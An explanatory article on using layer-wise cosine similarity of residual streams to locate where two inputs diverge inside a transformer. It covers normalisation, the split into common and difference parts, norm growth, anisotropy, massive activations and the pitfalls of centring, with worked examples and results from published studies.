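# Layer-wise cosine similarity of residual streams: finding where two inputs diverge inside a transformer

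## What is compared when two inputs are run through a transformer?

Layer-wise cosine similarity compares how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes two inputs. The network represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer modifies. Researchers feed in two inputs that differ in one respect and take the vector at the same place in each. After every layer, they calculate how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, then plot the results against layer number. A fall in the curve suggests that the network has begun to represent the two inputs differently, and a later rise suggests that the representations have become more similar again. Whether either interpretation is right depends on what the vectors contain and how the network builds them.

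### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table learned during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model studied in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), each vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update with the same number of coordinates and adds it to what is already there. If h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, the next layer does this:

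m = h(l) + attention output

h(l+1) = m + MLP output

Each layer updates the residual stream as h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output. The MLP takes m = h(l) + attention output as its input, so its output depends on what attention has just added (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is also called the hidden state. At any depth, it equals the starting embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. Elhage and colleagues conclude that information a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

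Attention works through several heads in parallel. For the token at position i, a head computes a score for each position it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and forms a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions after multiplying them by a learned matrix. Models that generate text use causal attention, in which the available positions are i and the ones before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, implements this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) note in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from the last position. The position from which a prediction comes is called the read-out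 position. The final output step multiplies the last layer's vector at that position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Some current models do not follow the simple update rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a stream widened into several parallel vectors, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer before the new output is added. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises a proposal by the developers of the Kimi models to replace the plain sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Plotting a similarity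 curve for such a model would first require choosing which vector to compare. The following discussion applies to the standard single-stream design.

### Cosine similarity and why direction matters

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two residual stream vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Near 1, a small drop in similarity corresponds to a relatively large change in angle. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.9 to about 26. Some papers, such as *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), instead plot cosine distance,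 which is one minus the similarity. A peak in those plots is a trough in a similarity curve.

Cosine similarity discards length, and there is a good reason to want that. In nearly all modern models each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream and not the stream itself, and so does the final output step. Two versions of the operation are common:

LayerNorm(h) = g × (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h) + b

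RMSNorm(h) = g × h / (root mean square of h)

Here the mean, standard deviation and root mean square are computed over the coordinates of h, while g and b are learned vectors that act coordinate by coordinate. In Ferrando and colleagues' geometric interpretation of LayerNorm, subtracting the mean removes the component of h along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation places the result on a sphere of fixed radius. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction. Both operations give the same output for h and 5h, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. If two hidden states differ only in length, the next block therefore computes the same update for both.

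Length would also make layers hard to compare with one another, because hidden states get longer with depth. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026), a study of how to estimate the difficulty of maths problems, replaced the last-position vector after layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector, let the model continue, and compared the result with the undisturbed run over about a hundred problems. The straight-line distance between the two vectors nearly quadrupled, from 122 at layer 26 to 467 at layer 35, mostly because the vectors got longer. The undisturbed vector's length rose from 86 to 309 between those layers, and the cosine was 0.001 at both.

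In the same experiment, a random vector had a cosine similarity of almost zero with the real one, which illustrates how little similarity chance produces in a space of this size. Real hidden states are more similar to each other, even when they come from different prompts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last-position vectors of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models it examined, and about 0.8 in its Pythia model.

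Because of normalisation, two residual streams with a cosine of exactly 1 give the next block the same input. But a cosine of 0.95 does not determine how much the block's responses differ, because the learned vector g stretches some coordinates more than others, and the block's weights then amplify some directions and ignore others. For example, a difference along (1, 1, …, 1) lowers the cosine, but LayerNorm removes it before any block can respond. Length also still matters, because the block's update is added to the stream without normalisation, so the same update turns a short vector further than a long one.

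### One pair of prompts, step by step

The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" form a matched pair, meaning two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and are otherwise the same. If each word is one token, the prompts differ only at position four, and both end in "is" at position five. The model in this example has 32 layers.

1. Run the first prompt and store the vector at position five before the first layer and after each of the 32 layers.
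2. Run the second prompt and store the same 33 vectors.
3. For each depth, compute the cosine similarity of the two stored vectors.
4. Plot the 33 values against depth.

Plotting the cosine similarity at each layer gives the pair's similarity curve. One pair is weak evidence, so researchers usually average the curves of many pairs and report the spread. Studies differ in which vectors they compare. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), which compares English and Chinese versions of reasoning problems, takes the vector at the final token of the passage that states the causes. *LinguaMap* (2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, since a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. Scott and colleagues compare the vectors at an ambiguous word, such as "bank", in two different sentences.

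In the example, the curve must start at 1 because the two vectors at position five are identical before the first layer. Both runs start with the embedding of "is" there. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector that encodes the position, but the position is five in both runs. Others use rotary position encoding, which acts inside the attention computation and, as Elhage and colleagues observe, leaves the stream free of positional information.

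In the first layer, a head at position five then scores the five available positions. Position four supplies "France" in one run and "Japan" in the other, while the other four positions supply the same vectors in both. The score for position four therefore changes, and because the weights must sum to one, the weights on the other positions can shift too. The weighted sums differ, and so do the vectors at position five once attention has added its output. The MLP could not have introduced this difference, because it works on one position at a time and gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Once the difference exists, however, the MLP can enlarge it, shrink it or change its direction, and later layers continue from the result. Every departure of this curve from 1 therefore comes from information that attention brought over from position four.

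At positions one to three, the curve stays at 1 through all 32 layers because causal attention prevents these positions from attending to tokens on their right. At position four, it starts below 1 because the embeddings of "France" and "Japan" differ. The flat curves can be used to check the code, since if the vectors at a position before the first difference disagree by more than rounding error, the two inputs are probably misaligned. The experiment with the random vector passes the corresponding check, with a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0 between the two runs at every layer below the replacement.

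Some published curves omit the starting point. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) records the stream only after each complete layer and leaves out the embedding. The first value in the example would then already include the first layer's attention, and could be below 1. Fernando and Guitchounts record twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, which gives 64 points for the same 32 layers. To interpret a statement such as "the inputs separate at layer 3", the reader therefore needs to know how the study counts its recording points.

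### Two inputs, or two layers

Much of the literature applies the same formula to a single input, comparing its vector before and after a layer to judge how much the layer changes it. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that in Meta's OPT-175B, the similarity between consecutive layers is around 0.99 from the second layer on, with the largest change in the first. They sped the model up with a small predictor that picks in advance which parts of the next layer matter for the current token, which is possible because neighbouring layers receive such similar inputs. Lawson and colleagues measured the same similarity over 10 million tokens and found it higher in larger models. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) extended the comparison to all pairs of layers in an image-classifying transformer.

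Finding where two inputs diverge requires comparing their vectors with each other, because the similarity between adjacent layers does not determine the similarity between inputs. Suppose two vectors start out identical and a layer turns each by 8 degrees in opposite directions. Each has a cosine of 0.99 with its value before the layer, but the cosine between the two is now 0.96. After five such layers they are 80 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.17, even though each layer changed each vector only slightly. Conversely, a layer that turns two identical vectors by 90 degrees in the same way gives an adjacent-layer similarity of 0 but leaves the similarity between the two at 1.

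### Four other measurements

Studies of similarity curves often combine them with other methods, of which four recur.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples. If it classifies new examples correctly, that layer contains information that distinguishes the classes, and a weighted sum can extract it. For instance, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to tell French text from English.

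The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a provisional next-token prediction at that layer.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P differs from another, Q. It is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the token's probability under P times the logarithm of the ratio P/Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Unlike cosine similarity, it generally changes when P and Q are swapped.

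Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in another run, then computes the remaining layers. The change in the output measures how much that hidden state matters to the prediction. Kulumba and colleagues express this effect as the percentage of the original behaviour that the copy restores.

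## What makes the two vectors move apart, and what makes them look alike again?

A similarity curve moves when the difference between the two vectors changes in size relative to what they have in common. For any two residual-stream vectors a and b, let

c = (a + b) / 2

d = (a − b) / 2

Then a = c + d and b = c − d, where c is the common part of the pair and d is the difference part. The straight-line distance between a and b is twice the length of d.

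This split does not cleanly separate shared meaning from unshared meaning. Suppose the prompts about France and Japan have identical streams at position five until attention adds a vector f in one run and a vector j in the other. The difference part is then (f − j)/2, and the common part, c, is the identical stream plus (f + j)/2. Anything f and j share, perhaps because both names are countries, ends up entirely in c.

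### From the two parts to the cosine

Multiplying out the products gives three equations:

a · b = ‖c‖² − ‖d‖²

‖a‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 c · d

‖b‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 c · d

The two vectors have equal lengths exactly when c · d = 0, that is, when the common part and the difference part are at right angles. In that case

cos(a, b) = (‖c‖² − ‖d‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)

The cosine depends only on the ratio of d's length to c's. It is 0.98 when d is a tenth as long as c, 0.80 at a third, 0.60 at half, and 0 when the two are equally long.

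For unequal lengths the general formula is

cos(a, b) = (‖c‖² − ‖d‖²) / √((‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)² − 4 (c · d)²)

The extra term shrinks the denominator, so the simpler formula gives too low a value when the cosine is positive. The error is about half a percent if one vector is 10 percent longer than the other, and 20 percent if it is twice as long. In the extreme case, where d points along c, the vectors differ only in length and their cosine is 1 however far apart they are. The simpler formula is probably adequate for most matched pairs. Guda (2026), a post on the geometry of residual streams, reports that the lengths of hidden states varied very little across prompts in the models tested.

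### What one layer does to the difference

Adding and subtracting a layer's equations for the two runs gives one rule for each part, where an update is everything the layer's two blocks add:

new c = c + half the sum of the two updates

new d = d + half the difference of the two updates

The residual path therefore carries both parts forward unchanged. The difference part changes only if the blocks produce different updates in the two runs. Writing e for half the difference of the updates, its new length follows from

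‖d + e‖² = ‖d‖² + 2 d · e + ‖e‖²

If e is at right angles to d, the difference gets longer. It gets shorter only if e points against d strongly enough for the negative term 2 d · e to outweigh ‖e‖². To remove the difference, e would have to equal −d. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so updates unrelated to d will usually lengthen it.

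A layer can also change the cosine without changing the difference d. If it adds the same update in both runs, e is zero and d stays the same, but the update changes c, which changes the cosine.

The curve rises whenever ‖d‖/‖c‖ falls, which can happen because the difference part shrinks or because the common part grows faster than the difference part. The table gives one example of each, both starting from the same early layer and assuming the two vectors have equal lengths.

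| | ‖c‖ | ‖d‖ | Distance between a and b | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Late layer, common part has grown faster | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Late layer, difference part has shrunk | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the cosine similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.92 even though the difference between the vectors grows to four times its initial length. A reader who saw only the similarity curve would wrongly conclude that the two representations had come back together. In the third row, the curve is identical, but the difference shrinks to less than half its initial length.

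The rise in the second row still matters for the next block, because that block receives a normalised copy of the stream. The difference part, divided by the length of the whole vector, falls from 0.45 at the early layer to 0.20 in both late cases, so the next block gets a proportionally smaller difference. The cosine doesn't show whether the network has removed part of the difference, as in one case, or kept all of it and added more, as in the other. A later block whose weights amplify that direction could still respond to the difference, and testing whether one does requires an intervention.

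For this reason a similarity curve should appear beside two other curves, the lengths of the vectors and the length of the difference part. If a paper gives the cosine and the lengths but not the difference, a reader can recover it. For vectors of equal length,

‖d‖ = ‖a‖ × √((1 − cos) / 2)

When the cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.92, the square root falls to about 44 percent of its starting value. The difference has therefore grown only if the vectors have become more than about 2.3 times longer; otherwise it has shrunk. This is only an estimate when the values are averages over many pairs, so it is safer to compute ‖d‖ for each pair before averaging.

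### How much residual streams lengthen with depth

Whether real streams grow by that much depends on the model. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. The length of the stream rose by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold overall. They left out the special token at the start of each text, which followed a different pattern. Most of the other models they tried also had stretches of steady exponential growth, but in some EleutherAI models the length fell in places, which surprised them. Lawson and colleagues later confirmed across 10 million tokens that the average length increases across layers.

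Some of the residual stream's growth follows from the transformer's design. Csordás, Manning and Potts explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) that normalisation gives every block of an untrained model an input of the same size, so the blocks' outputs have the same expected length too. The stream gets longer as these outputs add up, so each new output is a smaller fraction of it. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training procedures include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

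Heimersheim and Turner found evidence of such compensation in GPT2-XL. The matrices through which attention writes to the stream get larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random inputs of fixed size into the MLPs, the outputs between layers 30 and 43 grew at the same rate as in normal operation, though they were much too large overall. Their preferred explanation, which they describe as a guess, is that normalisation makes it hard for a block to cancel what is already in the stream, because it removes the stream's length from the block's input. On this account, it is easier for the block to write new content slightly larger than the old, which makes the old content relatively smaller. This is the case in the second row of the table, where a difference written early stays in the stream at full length while later content outgrows it.

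More recent measurements vary widely between models. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) found that the stream lengthened by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed. If pairs of prompts in each model produced the same curve over those layers, rising from 0.60 to 0.92, the difference part would nearly double in length in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base but shrink by about a third in Gemma-2-2B.

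Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe much larger growth, often several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, since they measure from the embeddings and Dhor and Chen measure from the first layer they analysed. Srivastava and Kanan also list designs that limit the growth. Layer-Norm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of each block by a factor that decreases with depth, and Peri-Norm normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. Their own design, which reduces what each block reads and amplifies what it writes, increases the growth instead. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the standard version, or roughly 2 to 10 times the length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds each update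 at a controlled size and at right angles to the stream, and in one configuration this made the stream about 120 times shorter than in the baseline model. Comparing the cosine curves of two such architectures without their lengths would be little help in judging which of them preserves differences better.

### Which part do the updates enlarge?

The cosine rises only if the layers' updates enlarge the common part of the two streams by a larger proportion than the difference part. If every layer instead added 5 percent of the stream to itself in both runs, both parts would grow by 5 percent and the cosine would not change.

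Heimersheim and Turner calculated how fast the stream in GPT2-XL would lengthen if each block's output were unrelated to what was already there. The stream actually grew much faster, so the outputs must point partly along the existing stream. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream just before that output was added, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and then largely negative until about the middle of the network, where it switched sharply to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as erasing existing features and positive values as strengthening them.

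Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurement on three datasets and found the same pattern. They used twelve models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from the Qwen-2.5 family or derived from it. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the switch from negative to positive came between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the network.

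Neither study shows whether this switch contributes to a late rise in a similarity curve, because neither compared two inputs or measured d. A link is plausible because most of each vector in a closely matched pair is common part, so an output that points along the stream mainly lengthens the common part. But when the cosine between two runs is 0.98, the difference part is only a tenth as long as the common part and barely affects a comparison with the whole vector. A block could therefore strengthen the stream overall while writing against the difference, or the reverse. Csordás and colleagues also note that if a block writes new features while strengthening old ones, the new ones do not show up in this measure. Computing d · e directly at each layer would settle the matter for a given pair.

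The size of each layer's update relative to the stream limits how fast the cosine can change. Liu and colleagues found that in OPT models the stream is much longer than what a block adds to it. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues saw the relative contribution of each layer drop sharply near the middle and rise again in the last few layers. An update one-twentieth as long as the stream can turn it by at most about 3 degrees. Raising the cosine from 0.60 to 0.92 means reducing the angle between the vectors from 53 to 23 degrees, which would take at least six such layers even if both vectors turned directly toward each other in every layer. An abrupt change in a late layer therefore requires an unusually long update.

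### Replacing one hidden state in Qwen-2.5-3B

With two prompts, a researcher does not control the difference that enters the stream. The experiment in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, which replaced the last-position vector of Qwen-2.5-3B after layer 26, put one in by hand. The authors used 100 GSM8K problems and tried two replacements: the random vector, which had the same length as the original, and the zero vector. These are the averages for each, compared with the normal run, up to layer 35, the last:

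| Layer | Cosine, random vector | Distance, random vector | Cosine, zero vector | Distance, zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 26 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.001 | 122 | 0 | 86 |
| 27 | 0.130 | 155 | 0.136 | 148 |
| 28 | 0.095 | 187 | 0.071 | 177 |
| 30 | 0.003 | 258 | 0.021 | 238 |
| 32 | −0.005 | 341 | 0.136 | 301 |
| 34 | 0.205 | 426 | 0.361 | 371 |
| 35 | 0.001 | 467 | 0.017 | 415 |

The cosine with a zero vector is undefined because the formula divides by the vector's length, so the 0 at layer 26 is a convention. The random-vector averages cover 96 of the 100 problems. They exclude the other four, where the distance rose to between 10,000 and 100,000 in later layers.

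Between layers 32 and 34, the cosine rises for both replacements, from about 0 to 0.205 and from 0.136 to 0.361, even though the distance between the runs grows by roughly a quarter. In this real model, as in the second row of the worked example, the common part grows faster than the difference part. One layer later the cosine is back near zero, so a researcher who stopped recording at layer 34 could easily have reported the start of a recovery.

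From layer 26 to layer 35, the normal run's vector grew in length by a factor of 3.6, and its distance from the random-vector run's vector grew by a factor of 3.8. Because the common part and the difference part grew at about the same rate, the cosine was about the same at layer 35 as at layer 26.

The paper concludes that the remaining layers carry the perturbation forward without correcting it. The distances show that nothing pulled the runs back together, but they don't establish that the difference at layer 35 is still the one that went in at layer 26. The residual path alone would have kept the distance at 122, so the blocks added most of the final 467, possibly in new directions. The cosine between the difference parts at layers 26 and 35 would show whether the direction changed, but the paper does not report it.

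The paper also argues that the replacement does not redirect attention, because the attention each prompt token receives changed by only about 0.00001 on average. This is weak evidence because the average covers every position, while causal attention means the replacement can affect attention only at the last position during prompt processing. In a 150-token prompt, even completely redirecting attention at that position would change the average by less than 0.0001.

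### How an inserted difference compares with a difference between prompts

In the France and Japan prompts, the vectors at position four differ in every layer, so attention can bring new information about the country into position five at layer 3, again at layer 10 and again at layer 20. If the two vectors at position five are still apart at layer 30, the original difference may have survived along the residual path, or attention may have kept supplying new differences from position four. Inserting a vector at the last prompt token rules out new differences from earlier positions, because those positions hold the same vectors in both runs. Every difference at that position in later layers therefore comes from the inserted vector.

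This control makes the experiment less realistic. Substituting a random vector removes everything the model had computed at that position, so the difference part is as long as the common part from the start. Two matched prompts usually differ by much less, and in directions the network itself produced, which its later weights may be suited to handling. The four runaway cases suggest that some of these inputs were far outside the model's normal range. The replacement also came late, with nine of the 36 layers remaining.

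A different intervention led to a strong recovery. Guda rotated a small part of the hidden state once, at an early layer. This part consisted of the few directions in which prompts vary most, after excluding the direction of the predicted token. It was turned by more than 90 degrees, but in the dense models, which use all of their weights for every token, it was back within about one degree of its normal orientation by the second-to-last layer. More layers followed the intervention than in the Qwen experiment, and most of the original vector was still intact. Here too, the angle could have closed in two ways. The later blocks may have written updates that opposed the rotated content, or they may have added so much of the normal content that the rotated remainder no longer affected the direction.

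## How do a shared mean and a few large coordinates distort the curve?

Some of the common part of a pair of vectors is not specific to that pair. In many models, hidden states lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction whatever the input, so even unrelated prompts have a clearly positive cosine similarity. Researchers call this tendency anisotropy and measure it as the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs. Anisotropy raises the whole similarity curve and limits how far a difference between two inputs can lower it.

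### How a shared mean compresses the scale

Let μ be the mean hidden state at some layer, and write two hidden states as a = μ + u and b = μ + v. If u and v have the same length r and are at right angles to μ, then

cos(a, b) = A + (1 − A) × cos(u, v), where A = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + r²)

For unrelated inputs, cos(u, v) averages about zero, so A is the anisotropy. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports averages of about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia over 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, and these barely change from layer to layer. The formula gives a shared mean about half as long as the remainder that distinguishes one prompt from another in Llama, and about twice as long in Pythia.

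| Similarity of the remainders, cos(u, v) | Raw cosine if A = 0.2 | Raw cosine if A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A raw cosine of 0.90 in Pythia therefore corresponds to one of 0.60 in Llama. Someone who plotted both curves on the same axes would conclude that Pythia separates the inputs much less, even though the remainders differ equally in the two models.

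The same problem arises between layers of one model. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity of random words at each layer of GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). Each average used 1,000 word occurrences randomly sampled from sentences in text-similarity benchmarks. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. It also rose with depth in BERT and ELMo, though less regularly.

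Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector depends on its sentence, and corrected for anisotropy by subtraction:

adjusted similarity = similarity of one word across contexts − similarity of random words at that layer

The correction can reverse a conclusion. A similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" looks high, but if random pairs of words average 0.99, they are less alike than the average random pair.

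Subtracting the baseline corrects the level of the curve but not its scale. By the formula above, the adjusted value is (1 − A) × cos(u, v), which cannot exceed 1 − A. If cos(u, v) were 0.5 throughout GPT-2, the adjusted similarity would be 0.2 where A is 0.6 and 0.005 where A is 0.99. In GPT-2's last layer, A is so close to 1 that the adjusted value could not have been much above zero whatever the vectors contained, though Ethayarajh took the near-zero value as a sign that words there are almost maximally specific to their context. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 − A recovers cos(u, v), as far as the formula's assumptions hold.

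Recent models are often just as anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 models at the layers where different languages overlap most. The average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in several models, including Qwen3-8B. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B and 0.982 for the instruction-tuned version.

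The studies sampled different vectors, so these figures don't show that Llama and Mistral are unusual. Holmström and colleagues used sentences in ten languages and tested no Llama or Mistral models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* compared only last positions from different prompts. It notes that another group compared tokens within one prompt and found that similarity increases with depth in Llama. Anisotropy can also change abruptly between layers. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the similarity of randomly chosen words jumps in the second layer of every Llama model tested and then declines. In those models, the similarity of any matched pair of words would probably rise at layer 2. The reference value therefore has to come from the same model, layer and token position as the curve.

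Cosine similarity can still be useful when anisotropy is high. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) used a speech model to search 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words, ranking them by a score based on cosine similarities. Each word occurred in ten recordings, and on average 55 percent of the top ten results were correct, against 17 percent with conventional audio features. Retrieval worked even in the last layers, where the cosines hardly varied. A curve that stays between 0.98 and 0.99 may therefore contain information, but its height and the apparent size of its dips mean little without the reference value.

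### A few coordinates can supply most of the similarity

Sometimes the shared direction lies almost entirely along one or two coordinates. For example, two vectors might both have the value 50 in one coordinate, while their remaining coordinates form vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other. Their dot product is 2,500 and each has a squared length of 2,600, so their cosine is 0.96, but it would be 0 without the large coordinate.

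If the remainders were identical, the cosine would be 1. So as the thousands of other coordinates go from unrelated to identical, the cosine rises only from 0.96 to 1. If a later layer then reduces the shared value from 50 to 10 in both vectors and leaves the rest alone, the cosine falls to 0.5. The curve shows a sharp divergence, although the difference between the vectors has not changed.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

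contribution of coordinate i = (aᵢ × bᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The terms add up to the cosine, so averaging each one over many random pairs shows which coordinates the anisotropy comes from. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 coordinates each. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed every cosine. The last column below gives the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

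| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

The same test gave more than 99 percent in the embedding layer of all three models. An uncorrected curve for GPT-2 is therefore based on nearly the whole vector at the start and mostly on three coordinates at the end, so its early and late values measure different things.

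The last column matters more for a similarity curve than the shares do. A large but constant coordinate raises every cosine by about the same amount, so which pairs are more alike still depends on the other coordinates. If the large coordinate varies widely, it determines which pairs are more alike. In the late layers of these models, the dominant coordinates both raised the cosines overall and determined which pairs were more alike.

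The coordinates that dominated the cosine also had surprisingly little effect on predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing these coordinates hardly changed the output. The mismatch between their share of the cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Across the models, they often mattered more than an average coordinate, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. Many of them responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

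Current models show an extreme form of this at the first token, where a few coordinates take very large values called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a small number of early MLP blocks. When a token's vector lines up with a trigger direction, these blocks produce an output that grows with the square of the alignment. The residual path then carries this output through the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once the massive activation appears, the token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction across later layers and inputs from different tasks.

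These values may be hard to remove through model design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because one stream has to serve two purposes. It gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for producing their answer, but the outlier at the first token formed again inside that channel. Both models were small, so larger ones might behave differently.

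A curve taken at the read-out position usually excludes the first token's vector, but a curve computed from the average of all positions includes it. Suppose two prompts each have 20 tokens, the first with a vector of length 1,000 and the others with vectors of length 10. Even if the other 19 vectors all point one way in one prompt and at right angles to that in the other, the averaged vectors have a cosine of about 0.97. If a matched pair begins identically, the first token has the same vector in both runs, so including it can only add to the common part. Leaving the first token out of the average easily fixes this.

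### Centring, and how it can go wrong

The simplest correction subtracts the mean of a reference dataset at the same layer:

h′ = h − μ

Lawson and colleagues centred the residual streams at every layer before comparing adjacent layers. Centring removes the shared mean, including any large coordinate that has the same value in every input. In the example with the value 50, the cosine drops from 0.96 to 0 if 50 is that coordinate's mean.

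What the centred similarity measures also depends on which inputs supply the mean. If μ comes from general web text, the vectors for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" keep everything that distinguishes questions about capitals from other text, so they probably remain very similar. If μ comes from a hundred prompts of the form "The capital of X is", centring also removes the shared template, leaving mainly information about the country. Both curves are valid, but a graph that shows them together should label which inputs supplied each mean.

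The worst choice is to take the mean from the pair itself. That mean is the common part c, so subtracting it leaves only d and −d:

cos(a − c, b − c) = cos(d, −d) = −1

Subtracting the mean of just the two vectors being compared gives a cosine of −1 at every layer where they differ. Taking the mean over a larger set that includes both inputs weakens this negative bias but doesn't remove it. The centred vectors of the set add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the average cosine over all pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1) for n inputs, which is −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and about −0.001 for a thousand. Taking the mean from a separate set of n prompts avoids this bias but introduces a positive one, because both centred vectors contain the same estimation error. Unrelated inputs then have an expected cosine of about 1/(n + 1), or 0.09 with ten reference prompts.

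Jeong's study shows how this can affect a conclusion. It built one vector for each of 21 emotion categories and subtracted their mean from each. It then chose as each model's best layer the one where the centred vectors had the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there. But that average cannot fall below −1/20, and it equals −1/20 at any layer where the centred vectors have equal lengths, however well the layer separates the emotions. The criterion therefore depends on how unequal the lengths are. The next section discusses baseline pairs, a different remedy that needs no mean vector.

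### Rescaling coordinates and removing directions

Centring does not change the variance of each coordinate. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks the size of the shared mean by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. When the vectors all have the same length, the square of this ratio is their average cosine. The ratio shows how much centring will remove, but not whether a few directions will dominate what is left.

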